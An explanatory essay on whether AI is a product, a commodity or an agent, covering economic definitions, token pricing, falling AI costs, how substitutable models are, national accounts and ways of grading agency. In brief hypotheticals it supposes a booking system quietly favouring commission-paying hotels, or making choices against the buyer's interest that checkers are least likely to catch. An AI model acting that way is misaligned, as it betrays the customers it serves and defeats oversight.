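# Is AI a product like any other, or does its agency make the category of commodity inadequate?

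## What do "product", "commodity" and "agent" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems reach most of their users as other software does, through a company that builds the system, sets a price and sells access. Hadfield and Koh (2025) observe in *An Economy of AI Agents* that economists have largely treated AI as a tool that firms add to production, and have studied adoption, jobs and growth. But some AI systems now do more than answer questions. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, which uses a web browser as a person would, by typing, clicking and scrolling.

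One view is that AI is a product, a made thing whose effects are the responsibility of its maker, seller and user. A competing view is that AI is an agent, and that analysts have to treat it as something that itself makes choices in markets and institutions. How far the two views conflict depends a good deal on how "product", "commodity" and "agent" are defined, since each word has more than one meaning.

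A travel-booking system illustrates the differences. Suppose a travel company sells one for a monthly fee. The system uses a language model, a program trained to predict text, which the travel company rents from an AI company. The AI company is the developer (it built the model), and the travel company is the deployer (it uses the model in a service). A customer asks the system to get them to Lisbon for a meeting on Thursday morning, for under €400, with no dawn flights.

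### Product and commodity

A product is something made and supplied to others for use. This definition covers where a thing comes from and who receives it, but not what it does once it is running. The booking system is clearly a product in this sense.

Liability law uses "product" more narrowly, for things whose makers are responsible for defects, often under strict liability, which doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. Lawyers still disagree about which software counts. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht describes how people usually divide the blame: customers are responsible for harm they cause by misusing a product, and the developer is responsible if the product causes harm when used as advertised. So our customer is responsible if she types in the wrong travel date, but the seller is responsible if the system pays twice for one seat.

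"Commodity" is harder to define. In the broad sense, it means anything produced for sale. Border (2000), in *Brief Notes on the Arrow–Debreu–McKenzie Model of an Economy*, uses it even more broadly, for any good or service that people may produce, consume or trade. The booking subscription, the flight and an hour of a human travel agent's time are all commodities in this sense.

In the narrow sense, a commodity is a fungible good, meaning that buyers do not care which unit they get or who made it. The booking system is a commodity in this sense only if customers would not mind swapping it for a rival's. This depends on the market and could change within a year.

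Economic theorists have a stricter definition than either. Arrow and Debreu (1954), in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, set out to prove that, under stated assumptions, there are prices at which demand does not exceed supply in any market. Because the proof needed exactly defined objects, they counted the same good at two places or two dates as two different commodities, and they counted all services as commodities too. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, defines a commodity in full as a good or service with specified physical characteristics, for delivery at a specified date and location, if a specified event occurs.

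By this standard, a seat to Lisbon on Wednesday evening and a seat on the same route on Thursday are different commodities. A hotel room that the airline provides only if it cancels the flight is also a different commodity from a room that is available whatever happens.

The reason for such fine slicing is mathematical. With ℓ commodities in the economy, a shopping list is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_ℓ) and the price system is a vector p of the same length, so the list costs

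p·x = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_ℓx_ℓ.

Each coordinate in the Arrow-Debreu model stands for one commodity and has one price. A single price could not work for two units that differed in a way buyers cared about, so units of the same commodity are interchangeable by construction, even when the commodity is defined so narrowly that only one airline sells it. By contrast, fungibility in the everyday sense is a claim about real goods that may turn out to be wrong.

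Arrow and Debreu enter the work a person supplies as a negative quantity in that person's consumption vector. A human travel agent therefore appears in their model both as someone who chooses what to buy and how much to work, and as the source of a service that has a price. Firms also make choices, and consumers own shares in their profits. In this theory, then, something can be a chooser even if its services have a price or it has owners. The booking system still doesn't fit neatly as either a consumer or a firm, because it has no income to spend and consumes nothing, and the standard model would treat it as equipment that a firm uses.

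### Agent

In economics, an agent is a decision-maker with objectives. In Arrow and Debreu's model, consumers choose the bundle they like best among those they can afford, and firms choose the most profitable production plan. Debreu later described agents more abstractly, giving each a set of possible actions and a rule for reacting to what the others do. In equilibrium, every agent's action is already its reaction to the others' actions. One of these agents is the impersonal market, which sets prices in response to excess demand. In this usage, anything with options and a rule for choosing among them can be an agent, even if it has no mind.

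Economists also use "agent" for one side of a relationship. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) define an agency relationship as a contract under which one or more people (the principal) engage another (the agent) to perform a service that involves handing over some decision-making authority. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting someone to act in your interest when you cannot fully observe or specify what they do. Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of this problem into three parts. When a customer uses a human travel agent who earns commission from an airline, the hour she spends checking fares herself is a monitoring cost. The money the agent spends on a guarantee to refund any overcharge is a bonding cost. The residual loss is whatever the customer still loses because the agent's choice was not the best one for her.

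In law, agency is a fiduciary relationship, or relationship of trust. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, says it arises when one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can change the principal's legal position through actual or apparent authority. Actual authority rests on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Apparent authority rests on what an outsider reasonably believes because of the principal's own words or conduct. For example, if a customer's conduct gives an airline good reason to think a travel agent speaks for her, the airline may be able to hold her to a booking even if she privately told the agent to wait.

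Under the Restatement's definition, both parties to this relationship must be persons and must consent. A legal person is an entity, such as a human or a company, that can hold rights, own property and be sued. However well booking software works, it is not a legal person, so it is not an agent in this sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry describes an agent, in very general terms, as a being with the capacity to act. On the loosest reading, this includes everything that has causal effects, which is too broad to be useful. Philosophers more often reserve the word for beings that act intentionally and for reasons, though some accept simpler goal-directed behaviour and count bacteria as minimal agents. Where AI falls on this range is disputed. A neutral working definition of agency is the capacity to act toward goals by choosing among options. This implies neither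 consciousness nor legal standing.

Autonomy, as distinct from agency, is how far a system acts without step-by-step human direction. A travel agent who has to phone the customer before every decision has as much agency as any other adult but very little autonomy in the job.

### How a language model becomes an AI agent

Engineers have added their own usage, after long disagreement. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, gathered 211 definitions from readers and settled on this one: a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A language model alone only continues the text it is given, so it can describe a trip to Lisbon but cannot look up tonight's fares or pay for a seat. Developers therefore connect it to tools, which are programs it can call, such as a flight search or a payment form. *Memorix* (2026) describes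 a cycle in which the model requests a tool, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's working text, and the model continues from there, as many times as the task needs. *Agentic Software* (2026) writes this as two repeated steps, aₜ = M(sₜ, memory) and sₜ₊₁ = exec(aₜ): the model M picks an action a based on the current state s and its memory, and carrying out the action produces the next state. The growing record of earlier steps serves as short-term memory. Developers can also add tools that store and retrieve notes about longer-lasting facts, such as the customer's dislike of dawn flights. The loop ends when the system reaches the goal or some other stopping condition.

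According to *Agentic Software*, this differs from older software because the decision logic is created while the system runs. A conventional booking site sorts flights by price using a rule that a programmer wrote in advance. An agent might have to help a customer who has ruled out dawn flights, has to be in Lisbon on Thursday morning and hasn't mentioned a hotel. Since no programmer wrote a rule for her case, the model works out a procedure when she makes the request. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent as both a generator of text and a controller that turns intent into procedures in the world.

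A system that meets the engineering definition has a model, some tools and a stopping condition, but it may or may not be an agent in the economist's, the lawyer's or the philosopher's sense. Willison himself thinks the word "agent" oversells these systems, because humans form their own goals and take responsibility for what they do, and in his view AI agents can do neither. Companies often use the word more loosely. He later noted that OpenAI's press material for an October 2025 event defined an agent as a system that can "do work independently on behalf of the user". "Independently" is a claim about autonomy, while "on behalf of" comes from the language of principals and authority, and a system could meet either condition without the other.

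### One booking, two descriptions

The Lisbon booking can be described as the sale and use of a product. The travel company assembled the system, tested it, set the fee and wrote the terms of service. The customer subscribed and used the system for its advertised purpose, and it returned a flight and a hotel room within budget. If it had charged her card twice, she would have complained to the company, which would have fixed the fault.

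In the agent version of the story, the system searched Thursday's flights and found that the only one arriving in time left at 6 a.m., which the customer had ruled out. It then looked at flights on Wednesday evening, which would require a hotel, but she had not said whether the €400 was supposed to cover one. A flight landing at seven would have left too little money for a room, so the system chose a cheaper one landing just before midnight, booked a room near the airport and paid. Hadfield and Koh call this role the proxy consumer. They point out that nobody can spell out their preferences over every possible combination of options, so the proxy has to fill gaps.

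Both stories can be entirely true, because the first is about who made and supplied the system and the second is about how this particular purchase came about. Philosophers of action make a related point about events. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. On one influential view, that is a single event, intentional under the first description and unintentional under the second. The card payment to the airline is likewise one event, both the output of software working as sold and the selection of one flight over another. The parallel is loose, since the philosophers are concerned with actions and not with kinds of thing, but it is enough to show that the system could select among flights and still be a product. Its selections could still be important if it is one.

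The descriptions do lead people to look for different causes when something goes wrong. Say the customer arrives exhausted and the meeting goes badly. Someone who thinks of the system as a product will look for a defect or misuse, and may find neither. Someone who thinks of it as an agent may suspect that the customer delegated too loosely, or that the system favors hotels that pay the travel company a commission.

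### Three claims inside one question

Calling "product" or "commodity" an inadequate category for AI could mean that AI doesn't belong in the category, that it belongs but the category leaves out something that matters, or that it belongs but the category is wrong to apply. People often shift between these claims, but each needs different evidence.

To show that the category doesn't fit AI, one has to show that AI lacks something the definition requires. Evidence of agency can't show this, because neither "made and supplied to others for use" nor "produced for sale" excludes things that choose. Evidence about supply might show it. A model that a developer trains and runs only in-house is made but not supplied to anyone. Leicht also expects some AI agents to go rogue, or to have instructions so vague that they are clearly no one's direct proxy, and in such cases it is hard to say who is supplying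 what to whom. The Lisbon system is far from such a case. Whether AI is a commodity in the narrow sense depends on whether buyers switch freely between makers, and whether it is a product in the legal sense depends on what statutes and courts say. AI could easily fail one of these tests and pass the rest.

Despite his title, Leicht defends the incompleteness claim. He grants that current AI systems are products, but objects that their growing autonomy makes it harder to divide fault between user and developer, and that rules written for single products miss effects that build up across a society. To assess this claim, we need to know whether analysis that leaves out the system's choices gives wrong answers. Hadfield and Koh supply a test for prices. Market prices still reflect what people want if each buyer is small relative to the market and the mistakes of AI shoppers are independent and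 average out to zero. If thousands of booking systems favour the same airline, prices may no longer reflect what people want. A defender of the product framing can reply that this bias is a flaw in the product, like a bathroom scale that reads heavy. That reply works as long as a list of the product's features is enough to predict the bias. It weakens if the bias shifts with how airlines, customers and other booking systems respond to it, because the analyst is then modelling the system's reactions, and something that reacts is what Debreu meant by an agent.

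Sales figures and accurate forecasts cannot settle whether it is wrong to treat AI as a product, because a practice can be real, profitable and well described and still be wrong. Karl Marx and Karl Polanyi raised objections of this general kind about human labour, though neither doubted that employers paid wages for it. An argument that the practice is wrong needs a moral premise and facts to which that premise applies. One such fact would be that the system is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. No one could learn whether the booking system has interests just by watching it make bookings. Other relevant facts concern people, such as how selling a certain kind of service affects a company's customers or workers.

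The first claim rules out the other two as stated, since both grant that AI is a product. The claims of incompleteness and wrongness can both be true. Agency bears most directly on incompleteness, because a system's choices may change what an economist or a regulator should predict. Agency alone does not establish wrongness, because a system could choose among flights without having anything of its own at stake.

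## What does economics explain by treating AI as an ordinary good?

An economist who treats AI as an ordinary good asks how sellers charge for it, how its price changes, what buyers could use instead, and what it adds to production. Economists have long-established methods for answering these questions, and none of these methods depends on whether the system makes choices. The best argument for treating AI as a product is that these methods explain much of what has happened in the AI market since 2023, including how AI can get much cheaper while the best models cost more and more to run.

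### Selling by the token

Developers mostly charge business customers for language models by the token, a chunk of text that is usually a few letters or a short word. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work with data, gives the list prices of the models it tested as of 6 October 2026. They ranged from $0.06 to $10 per million input tokens (text the model reads) and from $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens (text it writes). If the travel company in the Lisbon example pays the AI company by the token but charges its own customers a flat monthly fee, it can lose money on customers whose trips are complicated to arrange.

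A million tokens is a much less uniform quantity than a barrel of oil, because different kinds of tokens have different prices. An agent rereads its growing record of earlier steps each time it acts, and AI developers often charge less for repeated text that their servers have stored, or cached. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the cost of coding tasks at the list prices of one model, Kimi K3. At the lowest reasoning setting, cached input made up 90% of the tokens but 27% of the cost, while output made up less than 4% of the tokens and 54% of the cost.

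Buyers also have trouble predicting how many tokens a job will take. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varied widely between problems and between runs, and that using more tokens did not lead to a higher success rate. Buyers want finished work, which token counts measure poorly. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like to stop counting tokens and charge business customers only for completed work. OpenAI would then bear the risk of a long job, as a builder does after quoting a fixed price.

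### How fast AI is getting cheaper

Each year's models can do things that the previous year's could not, so a comparison of prices over time has to hold ability constant. The research organisation Epoch AI does this with benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks at different dates. One of them, GPQA Diamond, is a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on it for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored just as well for $0.0004 a question.

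Across the five benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, which compounds to a 13-fold drop each year. The decline was steepest, at 66% a quarter, just after a model first reached the score, and slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. The prices of new drugs and computer chips often fall in a similar way.

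Nils Lehr, commenting on their article, objected that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy to users. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on this in *The Price of Progress* by looking separately at open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Companies that host these models compete closely and should have little room for a markup. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, Gundlach and colleagues still found a roughly threefold improvement each year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This doesn't rule out subsidies, since a hosting company can lose money too, but subsidies are unlikely to explain the whole fall.

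Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given benchmark score, across all models on the price-performance frontier, fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. Over the same period, the cost of running the best available models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, because newer models were larger and generated more tokens while reasoning.

Government statisticians need something different from Epoch's figure. They want the average price change across everything on sale, whereas Epoch follows the cheapest route to a fixed score. One method, the matched-model index, follows the price of each model from month to month. It misses most of the improvement in AI, because a better model usually arrives at about the same price as the one it replaces and existing models rarely change price much. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, compares this method with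 a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on quality. In simplified form, the regression is

log pₘₜ = δₜ + βθₘ + error,

where pₘₜ is the price of model m in month t, θₘ is a capability score estimated from 64 benchmarks, and β is how much buyers pay for extra capability. The month terms δₜ then show how the price of constant quality changes.

From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by about 7% a year and the hedonic index by about 40%. The average posted price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the entire quality-adjusted fall came from better models.

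Zhu's 40% is far below Epoch's 13-fold drop, which is about 92% a year. Much of the gap is probably due to differences in method. Zhu averages the price of a token over the whole market, while Epoch uses the cheapest way to answer a question and covers a longer period. Zhu's figure is also shaky. Six of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale show signs that newer models may have seen the questions in training. Leaving out those six barely changes the ranking of the models, but it lowers the estimated fall to about 30% a year. Two months account for half of the total fall, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026.

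Zhu withdrew a result about the price of a completed task from the first version of the paper. Zhu had only a single measurement, from the summer of 2026, of how many tokens each model uses per task, and had to apply it to every earlier month. The resulting estimates cannot show whether the price rose or fell, and they cover too few of the cheapest models to test Epoch's finding. Tokens have clearly become cheaper for a given quality, but nobody has shown the same for finished work across the market.

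Economists can also study how falling prices affect spending. In early 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox, the idea that total consumption of a resource may rise when it becomes cheaper or more efficient to use. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how demand for AI models responds to price, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, and from Microsoft's cloud service. Their preliminary short-run elasticity is just above one, meaning that a 10% price cut raises use by slightly more than 10% and leaves total spending almost unchanged. They conclude that the scope for a Jevons effect is limited, although over several years buyers may find uses for cheap AI that a short-run estimate misses.

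### What a finished task costs

Consider an office task that costs $40 when a person does it by hand. An AI system can attempt it for $4, and a person then spends $6 worth of time checking the result. The system succeeds 80% of the time, and when it fails, someone redoes the task by hand. Writing a for the cost of the AI, c for the check, h for the work by hand and p for the success rate, the expected cost is

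a + c + (1 − p)h = 4 + 6 + 0.2 × 40 = $18.

The company saves $22 per task on average. It breaks even at a success rate of (a + c)/h, which here is 10/40, or 25%, so under these assumptions a system that fails on seven tasks out of ten is still worth using.

A fall in the price of tokens can have little effect on the price of work when most of the cost is human time. In the same example, if the AI's own cost dropped 13-fold, from $4 to about 31 cents, the expected cost of the task would fall by only about 20%, from $18 to $14.31. Making the system more reliable would help more. Raising the success rate from 80% to 95% at the original price would reduce the expected cost to $12.

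A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that using leading models for tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, costs roughly 3% of what a human would. If a human would cost $40 for a task, the AI costs $1.20. If checking each result costs $6 and half of the tasks are redone by hand, the average cost per task is $27.20, of which the AI accounts for less than 5%.

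The calculation assumes that failures are random and that the check catches them. Suppose instead that the checker misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure costs the company $600 in refunds and repairs. The expected cost rises to $29.20, as follows:

10 + 0.18 × 40 + 0.02 × 600 = 29.20.

If each missed failure cost $1,140, the company would do just as well without the AI. A faulty legal filing or a payment to the wrong account could easily cost more than that, and careful checking may cost more than $6.

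Failures may also cluster on the hard cases. Suppose the system fails on the tasks that take a person longest, which cost, say, $80 each by hand against $30 for the rest. The average cost by hand is still $40, but the expected cost with AI rises from $18 to $26. A manager who can recognise the hard cases in advance can send them straight to a person and cut the expected cost to $24. The problem is worse if the system makes choices against the buyer's interest, since its failures may then be the ones a checker is least likely to notice.

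These complications also apply to machines and subcontractors, and a factory manager would recognise all but the last. The manager needs a success rate on the company's own work, which a benchmark score may not provide. Epoch AI's *Publications* page describes a November 2026 test of six models on Epoch's real work tasks. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

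### Can buyers swap one model for another?

Falling prices are consistent with AI being a commodity in the narrow sense, where one seller's product is interchangeable with another's, but they don't prove it. Televisions got cheaper for decades, and buyers still cared about the brand. A more direct test is to replace one developer's model with another's and see whether the buyer loses anything.

Some evidence suggests that buyers lose less than they used to. According to an article from IMD, a business school, open-weight models limit prices because no seller can charge much for a model once customers can run an equally good one on their own hardware. By mid-2026, according to the article, the best open-weight models were months rather than years behind the leading closed ones, so a developer with a new ability may not have long before customers can get it elsewhere.

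Prices have also moved as they would in a market with close substitutes. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks. Roytburg describes data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that the average price American businesses pay per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. She compares how sellers now price tokens to how they price salt or wheat. But part of this fall came from customers moving to cheaper and simpler models, which lowers the average even if no model's price changes. The share of use going to the most advanced models dropped from 53% to 45% in about a month.

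Venkatesh Rao makes a different argument in *Commodity Intelligence*. He had built a chatbot on Anthropic's Claude to write in the style of his older essays, and found that it would talk knowledgeably about subjects that bored him, so he had to add filters that imitated his ignorance. Rao concludes that language models are commodity intelligence because the knowledge they learn from is mostly common and widely agreed on. This may explain why different models give similar answers to general questions. But they could still differ in how well they do a job, just as two employees can read the same textbooks and do very different work.

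Evidence from the work models do, however, suggests that they are not interchangeable. *Same Context, Different Agents* found that models given the same context fell into groups with distinct habits, which it calls investigators, premature answerers and early stoppers. In the basic set-up, investigators cost an average of $1.97 per task, compared with $0.18 for premature answerers and $0.15 for early stoppers. Spreading the work across several cooperating agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 for investigators and by 4.0 for premature answerers. The gap between individual models was far larger. A run with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $8.46 per task, while a run with the open-weight model GLM cost at most $0.055. If a company swaps the model inside its booking system, the system may therefore search less thoroughly, or the software around the model may need rebuilding.

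Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. A May 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page found that Claude does better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than its general level would suggest. Demirer and colleagues found that no model dominated across uses, and that most firms in their data mainly used one model. This could mean that switching is difficult, or just that firms see no reason to pay for two similar products.

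The price gap between open and closed models is harder to explain if the models are interchangeable. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost 90% less than closed ones of comparable intelligence. If buyers saw them as the same good, sellers of closed models would have to cut their prices or lose their customers. Yet only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models, according to Roytburg. Buyers could be paying for reliability, support or data security, or for qualities that benchmarks miss. Anthropic has also charged nearly double OpenAI's average price throughout 2026. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, takes this as a sign that Anthropic has some pricing power, though he thinks that power is weakening.

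In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) gives another reason to doubt that open models will take over the market. New models from the leading developers are better than older ones and cheaper to run at any given level of performance, so a customer who wants last year's quality at a low price may not need to switch companies. For instance, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, making it cheaper than some Chinese open-weight models.

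Some users object to a substitute even when the seller offers it as an improvement. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, with the newer GPT-5. Many users complained that they missed the conversational style they had grown used to, and a higher score on a science exam did not make up for losing it. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

How interchangeable models are therefore depends on the use. A buyer who needs a million customer emails sorted into ten categories can test several models and take the cheapest that passes. Switching models for a long agentic task means testing the whole system again, and a customer with an AI companion may be paying mostly for the model's particular character. Abilities introduced a year ago are also much closer to being commodities than those introduced last month.

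In *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, Kannegieter (2025) wrote that the most advanced models had not yet become commodities, and that still looks right. If they did, he argued, profits would move away from the companies that train models, toward those that build applications on them and those that supply chips and data centres. In the Lisbon example, the travel company would pay less for its model and compete on how well it handles bookings, while the AI company would struggle to recover the cost of training.

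Much of what the AI industry sells is not fungible, so the wheat market is the wrong model for it. But AI can still be a product, or a commodity in the broad sense of something produced for sale. Economists have studied markets for differentiated goods, from cars to novels, for about a century.

### How national accounts record AI

Statisticians have had to classify AI because everything counted in gross domestic product (GDP) needs a category. The international rules for this are in the System of National Accounts, whose 2025 edition has a chapter on digital technology, the United Nations' *Digitalisation* (2025). During the revision, a United Nations guidance note examined whether AI is a machine or software, using the example of a self-driving car. Calling the whole car AI would imply that its main purpose is to reason and make decisions, when it is to move people and goods. The note therefore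 recommended treating the car as a vehicle that contains an AI system, and restricting the definition of AI to software.

Most countries and experts who responded to the United Nations consultation accepted the definition and generally agreed that AI belongs among intellectual property products, a class of assets that includes software and research. They were less sure about reporting it separately, because AI is hard to distinguish from other software. IMF slides on the update show AI as an "of which" item under computer software, so a country can report how much of its software investment is AI without creating a new kind of asset.

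Under this treatment, a developer's spending on a model that it will use for more than a year counts as investment, like spending on a factory. When the travel company buys tokens, it buys a service that it uses up in production, while a household's chatbot subscription is consumption. Company accountants often treat subscriptions similarly. Crowe's *How to account for AI spend under US GAAP* explains that the seller keeps control of the model and the customer usually can't take possession of it, so the customer often records the fee as a service expense.

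Classifying AI is easier than measuring its real output. Statisticians measure real output by dividing spending by a price index, so an error in the index causes an error in the result. If a country spends the same amount on AI two years in a row, its measured real output of AI rises by about 7% with a price index that falls at Zhu's matched-model rate, and by about 67% with one that falls at Zhu's hedonic rate. According to Zhu, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models without hedonic adjustment for software in its consumer price index. Statisticians had the same difficulty with computer chips, and they can deal with it without asking whether the software makes decisions.

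The accounts also have no entry for wages earned by software. The income an AI system generates goes into the profits of whoever owns it or uses it in production. Some economists still find it useful to think of AI systems as workers.

### Capital or workers?

In October 2026 an Epoch AI newsletter suggested that the computing capacity now being built could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Most economic models would count that capacity as capital instead. In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe production as a range of tasks, some of which machines can do. For a task z that either can do, output is

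y(z) = γL(z) l(z) + γK(z) k(z),

where l is the labour assigned to the task, k is the capital, and the two γ terms are their productivities. With wage W and rental price of capital R, a firm automates the task if R/γK(z) is less than W/γL(z), which means that a unit of output costs less by machine. The comparison of $18 with $40 is a small version of this, with the cost of checking and failures added.

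In this model, automation takes tasks away from workers, which tends to lower demand for their labour. It also cuts costs and raises output, which increases demand for labour in the remaining tasks, and new tasks may appear in which people have an advantage. Whether wages rise or fall depends on the relative size of these effects.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh take the approach further in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task a human can. They order tasks by complexity and assume that automation reaches steadily more complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of them are very complex, wages may rise forever. If there is a limit and automation reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if automation spreads faster than firms accumulate the capital that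 makes the remaining workers productive. AI is capital throughout the model, so even forecasting that well-paid human work will end does not require treating AI as an agent.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines computer emulations of particular human brains that take jobs, earn wages and spend them. Because the owner of a computer can copy a good worker cheaply, competition among copies drives wages down toward the cost of the hardware that runs each copy. In a model that treats AI as capital instead, competition pushes the rental price of a machine toward the cost of building and running it, so a firm would pay much the same whether it hired an emulation or rented a machine.

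The production function contains only quantities and productivities, so renaming k "digital labour" and R its wage changes neither the numbers in the equation nor the firm's decision. This works as long as γK is a fixed technical fact, as it roughly is for a lathe. Human productivity also depends on pay, supervision and what the worker wants. If the same were true of AI, a model that treated γK as fixed would omit these influences.

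The equation doesn't show who receives the income. In a hypothetical economy with a total income of 100, human workers receive 60, the owners of buildings and ordinary machines receive 25, and the remaining 15 is paid for the use of AI. If statisticians class AI as capital, labour's share of income is 60%. If they class it as labour, the share rises to 75% but human workers are no richer, so a union that saw only this figure might be misled about how well its members were doing.

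Changing the owner does change who receives the 15. If a few shareholders own the AI, they receive it. If every household owns an equal stake, they share it equally, and people whose wages have fallen recover some of the loss. In Hanson's scenario, emulations that keep their wages receive the 15 themselves and spend it on what they want, including computer time, so demand shifts toward those things. Output could start at the same level in all three economies, but they would differ in who is rich and which goods are profitable to make.

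## How much agency do current AI systems have?

How much an AI system decides for itself determines whether an economist can treat its productivity as fixed, like a lathe's. If agency is just goal-directed choice, many machines have some. People who deny that AI has agency usually mean something more demanding, so it helps to separate what the word can require.

### Five conditions for agency

The weakest condition for agency is adjusting behaviour to reach an outcome, as a thermostat does when it turns on the heating in a cold room. Choosing between means is a stronger condition, because it requires at least two routes to the outcome and some way of comparing them. Something responds to reasons if a consideration for or against an option can change what it does, even one its designer never thought of. A good travel agent, for example, rethinks the whole trip when a customer mentions that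 she is bringing a cello.

Setting one's own goals means deciding what to pursue, as the customer did when she agreed to a meeting in Lisbon. Answering for one's actions requires other people who can demand an explanation, assign blame and insist on a remedy.

| Condition | Thermostat | Chess program | Language-model agent | Company | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts behaviour to reach an outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
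| Chooses means | No, it has one switch | Yes, among legal moves | Yes, including means nobody listed | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to reasons | No | Only to the position on the board | Partly, and unreliably | Yes, through its staff | Yes, with lapses |
| Sets its own goals | No | No | Mostly subgoals of an assigned task | Yes, within limits set by law and owners | Yes |
| Answers for what it does | No | No | No, a person or company does | Yes, it can be sued | Yes |

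These conditions don't build on one another in a strict order. A six-year-old sets many of her own goals but has little legal responsibility. A company is legally responsible for a great deal, even though it acts only through its staff and machines.

The language-model column is the one people argue about. Customers give the booking system their reasons in ordinary language, so it can take account of the cello. But on another day the same system might ignore the cello and book a seat with no room for it. The system also sets subgoals, such as finding a cheaper hotel to stay under €400, but it didn't decide on the trip to Lisbon.

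### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to think about such cases without first settling what goes on inside the machine. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987) he distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, you ask what it is for and assume that it works, which is how most people predict an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, you treat it as a rational agent. You work out what it wants and what it should believe given its situation, then predict that it will do what it believes will best get it what it wants.

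A strong player can often guess a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen. Nobody can predict the move by tracing currents through the chip, or by reading the code in the time a game allows. Saying that a thermostat wants the room warmer and believes it is cold, however, adds nothing to what you can learn from its wiring diagram.

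Daniel Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a system's behaviour across many situations by treating it as having beliefs and desires, which he called taking the intentional stance, then it really does have them, and there is no further fact to discover. Critics such as John Searle reply that behaving as if one understands is different from understanding. In Searle's best-known example, a person who knows no Chinese follows English instructions for arranging Chinese characters, and so answers questions correctly without understanding them.

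An observer who takes the design stance toward the Lisbon booking can predict that the system will return a trip, but not much about which one. With the intentional stance, the observer can use the customer's instructions and the flight times to predict a Wednesday flight and a cheap hotel. If the system books the right flight in the wrong month, the prediction fails, and the observer has to go back to the design stance and look for a fault. On Dennett's view, how much agency the system has depends on how often such predictions fail.

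### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare AI systems more finely by grading them from 0 to 5 on four dimensions. They drew these dimensions from seven computer science definitions of an agent.

The first is autonomy. A system at level 3 does most tasks alone but relies on its principal for critical decisions, while one at level 5 needs no oversight.

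Efficacy is how much a system can affect its surroundings. It depends on how much control the system has and on the type of environment. Simulated environments count least, "mediated" ones, where people carry out what the system suggests, count more, and physical ones count most. A system with slight influence over physical objects therefore scores 3, the same as one with moderate influence through human intermediaries. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every type of environment.

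Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal directly, to breaking a goal into subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. Generality ranges from a single task, such as playing one board game, to everything people can do with their minds.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then grade four systems: AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go; ChatGPT-3.5 without tools; Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as browser control; and a Waymo self-driving car.

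| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These dimensions of agency don't produce a single ranking. The self-driving car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it can only drive. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but is far narrower. Which system has the most agency depends on how someone weighs the dimensions, and that will depend on what they are worried about.

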